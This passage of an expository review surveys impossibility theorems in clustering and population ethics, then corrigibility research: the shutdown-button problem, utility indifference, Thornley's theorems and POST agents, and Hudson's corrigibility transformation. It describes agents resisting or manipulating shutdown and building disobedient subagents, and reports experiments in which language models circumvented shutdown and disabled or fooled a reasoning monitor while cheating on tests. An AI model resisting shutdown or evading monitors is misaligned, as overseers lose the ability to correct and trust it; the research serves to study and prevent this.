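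Cohen-Addad and colleagues proved that single-linkage satisfies this axiom along with scale invariance and richness. They also studied the popular k-means method, which chooses k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. K-means can violate the new axiom, but satisfies it if the clusters are of similar size and every point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other cluster's centre as from its own.

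*On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) reports proofs that the impossibility remains even if consistency is weakened to cover only shrinking distances within clusters, or only increasing distances between them. A successful repair has to allow the number of clusters to change.

Another response is that the original axioms were never compelling. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) criticises consistency because it requires the output to stay the same however distinct the groups within a cluster become. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) objects that richness makes clustering hard to learn from data, and that consistency would mean k-means is not a clustering function. Ackerman and Ben-David argue more broadly that people have no agreed definition of clustering but do recognise some methods as examples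 of it, and that each of Kleinberg's axioms excludes at least one of these methods. This is strong evidence that the axioms describe something narrower than what people mean by clustering.

### Comparing populations

Population ethics has been harder to repair. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if we rank populations by adding up everyone's welfare (how good each life is for the person living it), enough lives that are barely worth living will outweigh any number of excellent ones. For example, 200 million people with a welfare of 1 have twice the total welfare of a million people with a welfare of 100. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Many philosophers looked for a ranking that avoids it, but the alternatives they found had other unwelcome implications.

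Early impossibility theorems in this field assumed that a good ranking must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which some philosophers were willing to accept. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, used a condition that is harder to reject, the last of these five:

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
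- General non-extreme priority: raising enough people from barely positive to very high welfare can make up for a slight loss to one person.
- Non-elitism: a slight loss to one of the best-off people can be made up for by raising enough of the worst-off to that person's new level.
- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of lives with negative welfare such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
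- Weak quality addition: whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. His proof uses a cycle of populations in which levels 1, 2 and 3 are the lowest positive welfare levels.

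| Population | Who is in it | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| P | A huge number of people at levels 1 and 2 | Non-elitism, applied many times |
| Q | Some excellent lives and a huge number at level 1 | Weak non-sadism |
| R | The same excellent lives and some terrible ones | General non-extreme priority, applied many times |
| S | Fewer excellent lives and some at level 3 | Weak quality addition, with general non-extreme priority |
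| T | As many people as in P, all at level 3 | |

It follows that P is at least as good as T. But T has as many people as P and all of them are better off, so T is better than P by egalitarian dominance.

### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley suggested two ways to make an AI system's objective explicitly uncertain. The objective can leave some comparisons open, or it can assign probabilities to several complete rankings, so that the system might be 70% confident that one population is better than another.

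Eckersley proved a lower bound on this uncertainty. Suppose the axioms produce a cycle of n comparisons. Every complete ranking must violate at least one comparison, so the probabilities of violation sum to at least 1, and at least one comparison has a probability of at least 1/n of being wrong. With three comparisons, a system's confidence in at least one of them can't exceed two-thirds. In longer cycles, the doubt about each comparison can be smaller. Arrhenius's proof uses some conditions many times, so a system could be almost certain of every step and still reject the conclusion.

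Leaving some comparisons between populations open does not avoid Arrhenius's theorem, because the theorem does not assume that the ranking is complete. Its conditions require certain populations to be ranked at least as good as others. A partial ranking that leaves one of those comparisons open therefore violates a condition, though less drastically than a ranking that reverses the comparison.

Parfit similarly suggested that populations may be only "imprecisely" comparable when one has more welfare in total and the other has more of the best things in life, such as art and deep friendship. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022), replied that a life can contain the best things and still be barely worth living. Sixty splendid years followed by twenty horrible ones might be such a life. So the best things need not disappear as welfare falls, and there may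 be no conflict between values to make the comparison imprecise. Arrhenius also pointed out that non-elitism compares a slight loss for one person with gains at least as large for possibly a great many people. Even if the comparison is imprecise when one person gains, it should become precise when enough people do.

Eckersley acknowledged that it is hard to say how a system with an uncertain objective should act. It could average its rankings, weighted by their probabilities, but if the average is a complete ranking, the theorem applies to it. Clustering-quality measures have a similar problem, because the conflict returns when someone has to choose. The system could also refer open comparisons to a person, which may be safer than acting on a confident mistake, but the theorem then applies to that person too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts Eckersley among several critics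 of modelling human values as a utility function. Some researchers have tried to solve the shutdown problem with incomplete preferences.

### A test for an artefact

An impossibility is an artefact if it comes from how an idea was formalised, not from the idea itself. We can test for this by changing the type of object being defined, the information it may use or the cases it must cover, and checking whether the conflict remains. We also need to check that the new version still does what people wanted the idea to do.

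Changing the type of object helped in clustering, at least for people who only want to evaluate partitions, but in population ethics the conflict came back. Arrhenius restated his theorems in terms of what people ought to choose, without using transitivity, and the result was a situation in which every available action is wrong. Denying that "better than" is transitive, as some philosophers do, would break the cycle from P to T but would not avoid this result.

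More information also helped in clustering, where supplying the number of clusters was enough. But Arrhenius's theorem already allows the comparisons between people that resolve Arrow's conflict, and it holds even if we know exactly how many times better off one person is than another. Less information does not remove the problem either, since *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* proves a version in which only some lives with positive welfare need to be comparable.

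One way out of the 2011 theorem keeps all five conditions in their informal form. Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson questioned the proof's assumption that a finite number of slight steps can lead from any level of welfare to any other. If no amount of mild pleasure can match a life with love or autonomy, there may be a gap that slight steps can't cross. If there is, a ranking that puts such higher goods first and uses lesser pleasures only to break ties satisfies the conditions.

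However, the conflict returns once actions have uncertain results. Each step can then be a tiny increase in one person's risk of losing a higher good, instead of a slight loss of welfare. It is hard to deny that large enough benefits to other people could make up for an increase of one in a trillion. But a trillion such increases make the loss certain, so a series of small steps crosses the gap.

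Restricting the cases has worked in clustering. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) shows that a version of k-means satisfies all three of Kleinberg's axioms if the clusters are far enough apart, though the required gaps are very large. For populations, *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* raises the possibility that rival rankings of populations may all favour the same climate policy. That would be enough for a government choosing a climate policy, but not for an AI system that has to compare populations in general.

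By this test, Kleinberg's impossibility looks largely like an artefact of the formalisation, while the one in population ethics looks much more like a conflict between the ideas themselves. The test can't prove that the ideas conflict, because someone may yet find a reformulation that avoids the impossibility. It also can't settle whether the axioms are desirable. Simon Knutsson, in an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, disputes the assumption that benefits to people who are already well off can make up for the suffering of others. Anyone who agrees with him can reject general non-extreme priority, and so has no reason to regard Arrhenius's theorem as a paradox.

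## What did desiderata and theorems establish about corrigibility?

Work on corrigibility began with an informal list, unlike the disputes about clustering and population ethics, which began with exact theorems. In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford, described four things a corrigible agent does. It tolerates or assists correction. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems or rewrites itself.

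By default, an agent that maximises expected utility has reasons to resist correction or shutdown, because it can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist. They thought it unsatisfactory to penalise deception and interference with the off switch, since an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways of doing so that the definition of "deception" had missed. They compared the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

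### A button and three steps

To study the problem in miniature, Soares and colleagues modelled an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes this and takes a final action. There are two utility functions. *N* is the programmers' first attempt to state their goals, which may contain mistakes, and *S* rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function *U* that meets five desiderata:

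1. *U* gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. *U* gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. *U* gives it no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. *U* gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises *N*.

The simplest combination uses *N* if nobody presses the button and assigns a fixed value *c* to shutting down if somebody does. Choosing *c* is difficult. Suppose the agent has three possible first actions, and interfering with the button in either direction reduces *N* by 1 unit.

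| First action | Chance of a press | Utility without a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 0.5 | 10 | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Make a press less likely | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Make a press more likely | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

If *c* is 5, working normally is worth 7.5, trying to prevent a press is worth 8.6, and trying to cause one is worth 5.4, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If *c* is 15, the same actions are worth 12.5, 9.6 and 14.4, so it tries to cause one. The agent works normally only if *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25.

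Theorems 1 and 2 of the 2015 paper generalise the example. The agent prefers any costly action that makes a button press less likely over working normally if *c* is low enough, and any that makes a press more likely if *c* is high enough. An agent that wants a press but can't reach the button might do harm to get its programmers to press it.

The safe range shrinks as the penalty for interference falls. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, it runs only from 9.775 to 10.025. Setting *c* to exactly 10, the most the agent can get without a press, would work here with any penalty. But a fixed payoff goes out of date. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 50 by carrying on, it has a strong reason to avoid a payoff of 10.

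### Utility indifference

Armstrong had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the payoff as circumstances change. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, *U* equals *N* without a press and *S* + *f* after one. The correction *f* depends on the agent's first action:

*f* = (expected *N* if there is no press) − (expected *S* if there is a press)

Suppose an action leads to an expected *N* of 10 if the button isn't pressed and an expected *S* of 1 if it is. Then *f* is 9, and the agent expects 10 either way. If the expected *N* rises to 50, *f* rises to 49.

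Three theorems describe what this achieves. After a press, the agent acts just as *S* recommends, because *f* is fixed by then and can't affect the final choice (Theorem 3). Before a press, it ranks its actions by their expected *N* if nobody presses the button, so it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely (Theorem 4). It therefore behaves exactly like an agent that maximises *N* and believes that nobody will press the button (Theorem 5). In the table, it works normally because 10 is more than 9.

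The same belief causes the first failure. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would lower *N* by 0.001 units. Letting them keep running would lower *S* by a thousand units, but *f* would rise by a thousand to compensate, so the agent writes software that lets them keep running. Theorem 6 states the general result that the agent will make this choice however small the gain in *N* and however large the loss in *S*. This violates the fourth desideratum.

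The second failure is that the agent "manages the news". Suppose *N* is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the agent can either watch the toss or build an arm that presses the button on tails. If it watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected *N* without a press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so building the arm raises expected utility from 5 to 10 without affecting the coin.

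This violates the third desideratum. If there were already an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would have a reason to remove it, which violates the second desideratum. Theorem 4 seemed to guarantee both, but it covers only actions that sacrifice *N* to change the chance of a press. The arm changes which outcomes go with a press without sacrificing any *N*, and the formal condition leaves out this kind of manipulation.

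### An open problem and its reputation

These failures don't rule out other combinations of *N* and *S*, or other kinds of agent. Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve the news problem. An agent that considers what would happen if nobody pressed the button, without treating this as evidence about the coin, expects 5 whether or not it builds the arm. They thought the problem with subsystems would be harder to solve, and also raised the possibility of giving up utility maximisation.

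They also noticed that the fourth and fifth desiderata can conflict. If "otherwise maximise *N*" means acting exactly like an *N*-maximiser until someone presses the button, the two desiderata conflict whenever *N* slightly favours a disobedient subsystem. A looser reading may avoid the conflict, but then someone has to decide how much *N* the agent should give up to keep its subsystems obedient. Letting it give up as much as necessary is a poor answer, since the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

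Koen Holtman, who has written several papers on corrigibility, complained that the 2015 paper started a "myth" that corrigibility is extremely hard. He pointed out that the institute behind it had not proved corrigibility impossible. He was replying to someone who asked why the institute's "supposed impossibility results" were false, which suggests that at least one reader had mistaken a failed candidate solution for an impossibility theorem. Holtman blames the candidate's failure on using conditional probabilities where the calculation needed counterfactuals, and says that later work, including his own, made indifference methods succeed.

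Holtman is right about what *Corrigibility* (2015) proved, but the paper also called the problem open and suggested the counterfactual repair itself. An agent with that repair still gains nothing from machines that obey the shutdown button, because it plans as if the button will never be pressed. Another participant in the discussion objected that having a correct utility function in a toy model doesn't mean engineers know how to train a real system to have it. Holtman accepted that claims about real advanced AI are speculative, whether optimistic or pessimistic. Corrigibility may still be very hard, but the 2015 theorems are weak evidence that it is.

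### Indifference against sensible bets

A more general theorem came in 2023. Maximilian Snyder, in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, considered an agent that should pursue a utility function while staying indifferent to some event, such as its own shutdown. Snyder used two conditions:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
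- Weak indifference: if one action has higher expected utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

The first is one way to make the fifth desideratum exact. The second follows from one way to make the second and third desiderata exact, because an agent that violates it gives up utility to change the chance of the event.

In Snyder's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. A correct bet pays 1. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He also tries to persuade the local king to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 0.1 chance of winning.

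| Courier visits | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, sane betting requires a bet on Southland. By weak indifference, it is better still to send the same bet to Southland, since this saves the fee whoever wins. But if the courier is going to Southland, sane betting requires a bet on Northland, and by weak indifference it is better to send that bet to Northland. This is the option the agent first rejected, so its preferences form a cycle.

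Snyder showed how to build such a case for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes. This is a full impossibility theorem, since no agent without cyclic preferences can meet both conditions in every case. The utility-indifferent agent of 2015 satisfies weak indifference, so it must bet badly. Suppose someone offers it a bet on its own shutdown, sealed in a container until long afterwards so that the bet can't influence whether the button is pressed. The agent wins one paperclip if the button isn't pressed and loses a million if it is. If the agent values paperclips, it accepts the bet, however likely a press may be.

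The shutdown problem may still be solvable despite the theorem, because a good agent might violate one of the conditions in a limited and harmless way. A reader of Snyder's proof argued that we should not want sane pure bets. For example, an AI system tasked with raising human intelligence could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also makes everyone love the AI. The chance that anyone presses the button might be close to zero under either plan. Sane pure bets would then require the virus, because it gives higher expected utility. Another reader instead rejected indifference, arguing that a corrigible agent should want to shut down when its users want it to.

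### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied which assumptions about an agent make the shutdown problem difficult. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines this problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper's theorems concern trajectories, which are roughly the possible "lives" of an agent, and lotteries, which give each trajectory a probability.

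The First Theorem links what an agent prefers to what it does. Its setting is a choice between leaving the button alone, trying to prevent a press and trying to cause one, where these actions change only the probability of a press. The theorem has six premises:

- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which others are available.
- Backward induction: it predicts its choice at the next step and takes this into account now.
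- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: it doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: moving probability between two prospects that it values equally makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: its preferences are transitive, like the rankings in Arrow's theorem.
- Better chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

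An agent that prefers the outcome it expects if its shutdown button is not pressed will therefore reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. For example, a robot that prefers finishing an errand to shutting down will block the button if doing so cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 10%.

The Second Theorem concerns how often an agent has such preferences. It assumes option set independence, transitivity and completeness. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it ranks anything better than X above Y and anything worse than X below Y.

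Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Suppose its life can be short or long, it can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either case, and it prefers more facts when comparing lives of the same length. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it must prefer one life to the other in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. To be useful, an agent needs many preferences between lives of the same length, and these give it many reasons to care when it shuts down.

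Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time and resources, which might be enough to discourage an agent. The Third Theorem addresses this possibility. It assumes option set independence, transitivity, completeness and Pareto indifference. Pareto indifference means that the agent is indifferent between two lives with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. The theorem applies wherever the agent is also patient, meaning that it will give up some utility now for a large enough gain later, and would refuse a small gain now if it led to a large enough loss later.

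The agent must then be willing to make an early sacrifice either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one. If it prefers carrying on to shutting down, it still does when carrying on requires an early sacrifice that a later gain outweighs. If it prefers shutting down, it has an even stronger preference for shutting down over taking a small gain now and carrying on at a large loss. If it is indifferent between the two, both conclusions follow.

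For example, suppose the fact-discovering agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and an extra day without discoveries makes no difference to it. It then prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down before tomorrow's work, so it would give up 50 facts to stay on. More patient agents are more useful, but they would also sacrifice more to stay on.

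These theorems cover more agents than the 2015 ones, because the agent need not maximise expected utility. An agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one premise, so a researcher can ask of each premise whether training could produce a useful agent that violates it, and whether the violation would help. According to Thornley, Armstrong's correcting term violates option set independence. Agents that didn't think a step ahead would be useless, and impatient agents would be less useful. In a "cursory look", Thornley found no premise for which both answers were clearly yes.

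Thornley doubts that anyone could verify that training had made an agent dislike interfering with the button, although such training looks like the natural choice. If trainers penalise an agent for blocking access to the button, it might learn to avoid only that, and might still be willing to persuade or threaten people or build a decoy button. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it when it has an unusually large amount to gain from interfering.

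Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more sympathetic to this way out. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he asks. Thorstad explains this by distinguishing what the dog wants unconditionally from what it wants given a request. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. Some such agents would care about having interfered with the button, so the First Theorem would not apply to them.

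Thorstad also argues that the theorems support fears of catastrophe only with further assumptions. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent that resists shutdown in ordinary cases might not do so when its actions would cause one. Evidence from real systems is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen language models solve maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. These results show that resistance can occur, but none of the tasks involved serious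 harm.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley proposes dropping completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a "preferential gap" between two options, meaning that it prefers neither, even when one of them improves slightly. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. No utility function can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint options, which have different utilities.

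*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) develops the idea of an agent with "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). The agent has preferences between many pairs of lives in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between lives in which it shuts down at different times. Here "prefers" means "reliably chooses", so an agent without a preference sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other. The agent still has no preference however much one of the two lives is improved, whereas a person with no preference between two ice creams would prefer one if it were improved enough.

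Thornley responds to the worry that such an agent would sometimes resist shutdown at random. He argues that real agents choose between lotteries, and that a competent agent never gives any shutdown time a probability of exactly zero. Its options therefore all include the same possible lengths of life, and it can have preferences between those options.

The next step uses a condition that Thornley calls Neutrality and illustrates with a wheel of ice-cream flavours. If you have no preference between the flavours on the wheel, you won't pay the seller to make one of them more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lives of different lengths won't give anything up to make a longer one more likely. Formally, if one option is at least as good as another for every possible shutdown time, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it.

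An agent that values only paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, there is a 90% chance that it shuts down early with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance that it shuts down late with 3. Resisting uses up 1 paperclip but reverses the odds, giving a 10% chance of an early shutdown with 0 and a 90% chance of a late one with 2. An ordinary maximiser expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. The neutral agent compares the two options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the shutdown is early, and 3 instead of 2 if it is late, so the neutral agent allows it.

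The guarantee holds only when the agent gives something up by resisting. It doesn't require the agent to have good goals, and the agent in the example cares only about paperclips. Thornley regards this as the main advantage of POST over teaching an agent everything that people want. The training method gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent's best policy is then to choose between lengths at random. Thornley reports that the method worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents.

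The 2025 paper also strengthens Neutrality to a condition called Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility as if it were certain that it couldn't change the probabilities of different shutdown times. Neutrality+ determines the agent's choice when one option is better if shutdown comes early and another is better if it comes late, a case that Neutrality leaves open.

### Do such agents become ordinary utility maximisers?

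The main objection is that gaps in an agent's preferences may not last. Someone might prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either one. They might then swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, and pistachio for plain mint, ending up with something worse than they started with. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences expose agents to losses like this, which would give a capable agent a reason to fill the gaps.

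Sami Petersen disputed this with theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent can protect itself by following a rule such as never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley makes a similar point. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect present ones in this way, but engineers only need to know that an agent can do it.

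The remedy raises another worry. After giving up mint with chocolate chips, an agent that follows the rule always refuses to swap pistachio for plain mint, which looks like an ordinary preference for pistachio to someone who sees only that decision. Petersen called this effect "trammelling", and a reader in the discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem* described it as preferences that are complete in practice. Max Harms, another corrigibility researcher, argued that if we treat whole histories of choices as the outcomes, an agent that follows such a rule does have complete preferences and maximises utility. Thornley answered that anyone can redescribe any behaviour this way, and that the relevant issue is whether the agent will give something up to change when it shuts down.

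By 2025 Thornley had conceded part of the point, writing that these agents' preferences "are complete in deployment". Outside training, every option involves the same possible shutdown times, and Neutrality+ ranks all such options. The agents do maximise utility, but they act as if they can't influence when they shut down. This differs from the utility-indifferent agent of 2015, which acts as if nobody will press the shutdown button.

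Snyder's theorem helps to identify a drawback of that attitude. Soares, who judged the contest that both Snyder and Thornley entered, suggested using the theorem to identify which condition a proposal fails to meet. Neutrality implies weak indifference about the time of shutdown, so Thornley's agents must sometimes make bad bets about when shutdown will happen. In the courier example, let a Northland victory stand for late shutdown, and let *w* be the fixed probability that the agent assigns to it. The agent makes the sensible bet in Northland only if *w* is below 0.45 and the sensible bet in Southland only if *w* is above 0.55, so it cannot make both.

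The problems from 2015 also return in new forms. Suppose that the arm is free to build, that the coin pays out only if the agent is still running, and that either choice leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown. If the agent builds the arm, a late shutdown nearly always coincides with heads. An early shutdown is worth nothing either way, so a neutral agent should build the arm. Thornley acknowledged in his original proposal that it might be hard to train a general preference against managing the news.

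Harms argued that a neutral agent that needs help may build an ordinary money-maximiser as a subagent, since that may be easier than building another neutral agent. The subagent would have the usual reasons to resist shutdown. Thornley replied that the neutral agent would not give up anything to hide what it had done, and that people could instruct it to build only corrigible subagents. Harms doubted that training an agent to follow that instruction would be any easier than training it to be corrigible. Thorstad objects more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce the performance of AI systems too much.

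### Did the theorems lead to the proposal?

The theorems were published first, in a journal in 2024, and the main account of POST followed in 2025. But both began in a single entry to the AI Alignment Awards, a 2023 contest in which Thornley won $16,000 and Snyder $11,000. The first half of Thornley's entry became the journal article. In the second half, Thornley examined the theorems' premises, argued that completeness was the most promising one to give up, and proposed preferential gaps between all lives with different shutdown times. Thornley also sketched a training method that rewarded agents for balancing their choices, as well as two principles for decisions under uncertainty that were forerunners of Neutrality.

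Thornley says that the theorems came first in the reasoning. The essay *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024) uses a simplified version of the Second Theorem to identify the proposal, and the 2025 paper describes the theorems as pointing the way to it. His account is credible, but a finished argument need not follow the order of discovery. The summary of the contest entry mentions only two theorems, so the third probably played no part. *What's hard about the shutdown problem* reached incomplete preferences by another route, inferring them directly from the behaviour that people want. Thornley commented that the Second Theorem was an attempt to make a similar point.

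The theorems made an older suggestion more precise. Soares and colleagues considered giving up utility maximisation in 2015, but wrote that it was not yet clear what could replace it. The Second Theorem identifies completeness as one assumption that can be dropped while keeping the rest of the framework, a change in the formalisation like those that resolved Kleinberg's impossibility. It doesn't determine where the gaps in the agent's preferences should go, so Thornley had to choose the time of shutdown as the dividing line. The argument that the agent won't resist shutdown also depends on its unwillingness to sacrifice anything to shift probabilities, which is not a premise of any of the three theorems.

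## What do explicitly constructed corrigible objectives achieve?

Thornley used theorems to decide which assumption about agents to give up. Rubi Hudson, Aran Nayebi and Max Harms instead each wrote down an objective for a corrigible agent and studied how an agent with that objective would behave. Hudson modifies the agent's existing goal, Nayebi adds safety goals that outrank it, and Harms replaces it.

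### A goal that accepts updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a procedure that turns almost any goal into one that accepts updates. A goal here is a reward function and a discount factor. An update is any change people make to the goal through a designated channel, including shutting the agent down.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's optimal actions would stay the same even if no update sent through a designated channel could change the goal. This must hold for any set of future states in which the updates fail.

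The construction has four steps:

1. Split each action *a* into two versions. The agent refuses any update that arrives during *a*₀ and accepts it during *a*₁.
2. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares only about the reward for its current action.
3. For either version, make that reward *Q*(*s*, *a*₀). This is the total discounted reward that the agent could expect under its original goal if it took the refusing version in state *s* and kept the original goal afterwards.
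4. Add a bonus δ, which can be any positive number, if the agent chooses the accepting version.

The agent still plans ahead, because *Q* includes long-term results. It receives the reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out.

Hudson gives the example of a robot that must reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile where a shutdown request may arrive, and a detour leads to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the chance of a request is one half, reaching the target is worth 90 by the direct route and 70 after the detour, and δ is 5.

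| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse updates | 90 | 90 |
| Go directly, accept updates | 45 | 95 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 70 | 70 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 70 | 75 |

Under the original goal, the robot does best by going directly and refusing. If engineers removed the option to refuse, the robot would press the button, since 70 is more than 45. Under the new goal, it goes directly and accepts.

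In the 2015 button example, the payoff for shutting down had to lie in a narrow range, because the agent received it only after a press. Hudson's agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so the bonus gives it no reason to cause a request. The agent also gains nothing from the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, because *Q* is calculated as if the agent refuses updates, and the expected payoff is therefore 5 with or without the arm.

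Hudson's main theorem is that the transformed version of any "basic" goal is corrigible in the sense defined above. Basic goals place no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. Under an assumption called Condition 1, the theorem also states that the new agent can behave optimally by always taking the accepting version of the action the original agent would take. An agent that does this earns as much of the original reward as the original agent would until the first update request.

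Condition 1 requires an action to have the same effects on the surroundings whatever goal the agent has. The agent's goal may affect only whether that goal is updated. The condition fails if people can tell which goal an agent has and treat the agent differently because of it. Hudson expects this to favour the transformed agent, since people would be more willing to cooperate with it.

Two further results limit the alternatives. No other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard, if performance is measured as though updates had no effect. And if enough different actions are available, an agent will let people interrupt it partway through an action only if its goal rewards actions in themselves and not for their results. Together these results are close to a characterisation theorem, but Hudson notes that they don't single out the transformed goals.

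### What Hudson's definition lets through

A goal can satisfy the formal definition of corrigibility even if an agent with that goal always refuses updates. One example is a goal with a discount factor of 0 that gives a reward of 1 for refusing an update and 0 for accepting one. The agent would still refuse if updates had no effect, so the goal counts as corrigible. The definition rules out refusing updates for the sake of later rewards, but not refusing them because refusal itself is rewarded. Hudson's agents accept updates because of the bonus, which the definition doesn't require.

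The construction also depends on the robot losing nothing by refusing. Suppose people cut the robot's power whenever it refuses a request. The direct route is then worth only 45 to a robot that refuses. Under the new goal, going directly and accepting scores 45 + 5 = 50, while pressing the button first and accepting scores 75. The robot would therefore disable the requests, even though it would have accepted one. Hudson also points out that the agent has no reason to avoid blocking updates if it loses nothing by doing so.

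To cover agents that create other agents, Hudson extends the objective. The extension assumes a known set of actions that create incorrigible agents and penalizes them enough to outweigh any possible gain. But Hudson leaves a full definition of the set to later work, and any such action left out of it goes unpenalized. Soares and colleagues warned of this problem with such penalties in 2015.

### Hudson's experiments

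Hudson trained small neural networks on a grid with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was a designated channel. Each active tile sent a shutdown signal with 90% probability, and the agent could disable it by pressing its button. With both tiles active, agents with the transformed goal accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum of 90%. Ordinary agents did so in 6% of runs, and agents given a large reward for shutting down did so in 9%. Agents that could not refuse pressed the designated tile's button in 62.5% of runs, much as the robot in the example would.

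In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that avoids unripe fruit. When fruit was scarce, the transformed agents accepted an update in 95% of tests, compared with 74% for agents with a large reward for accepting and 5% for ordinary agents.

The third experiment tested three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) on 64 coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Hudson told the models to cheat and warned them that their code would not run if a monitor found signs of cheating in their reasoning. When their stated goal was to pass without getting caught, they disabled the monitor in 73% of cases and tried to disguise their reasoning in 17%. With a goal based on the transformation, the rates were 1% and 0.1%.

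This last result is weak evidence for the construction. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor". A model that was only following instructions would produce the same numbers. The grid experiments are better evidence because their agents learned from the transformed reward itself.

### Several utilities in strict order

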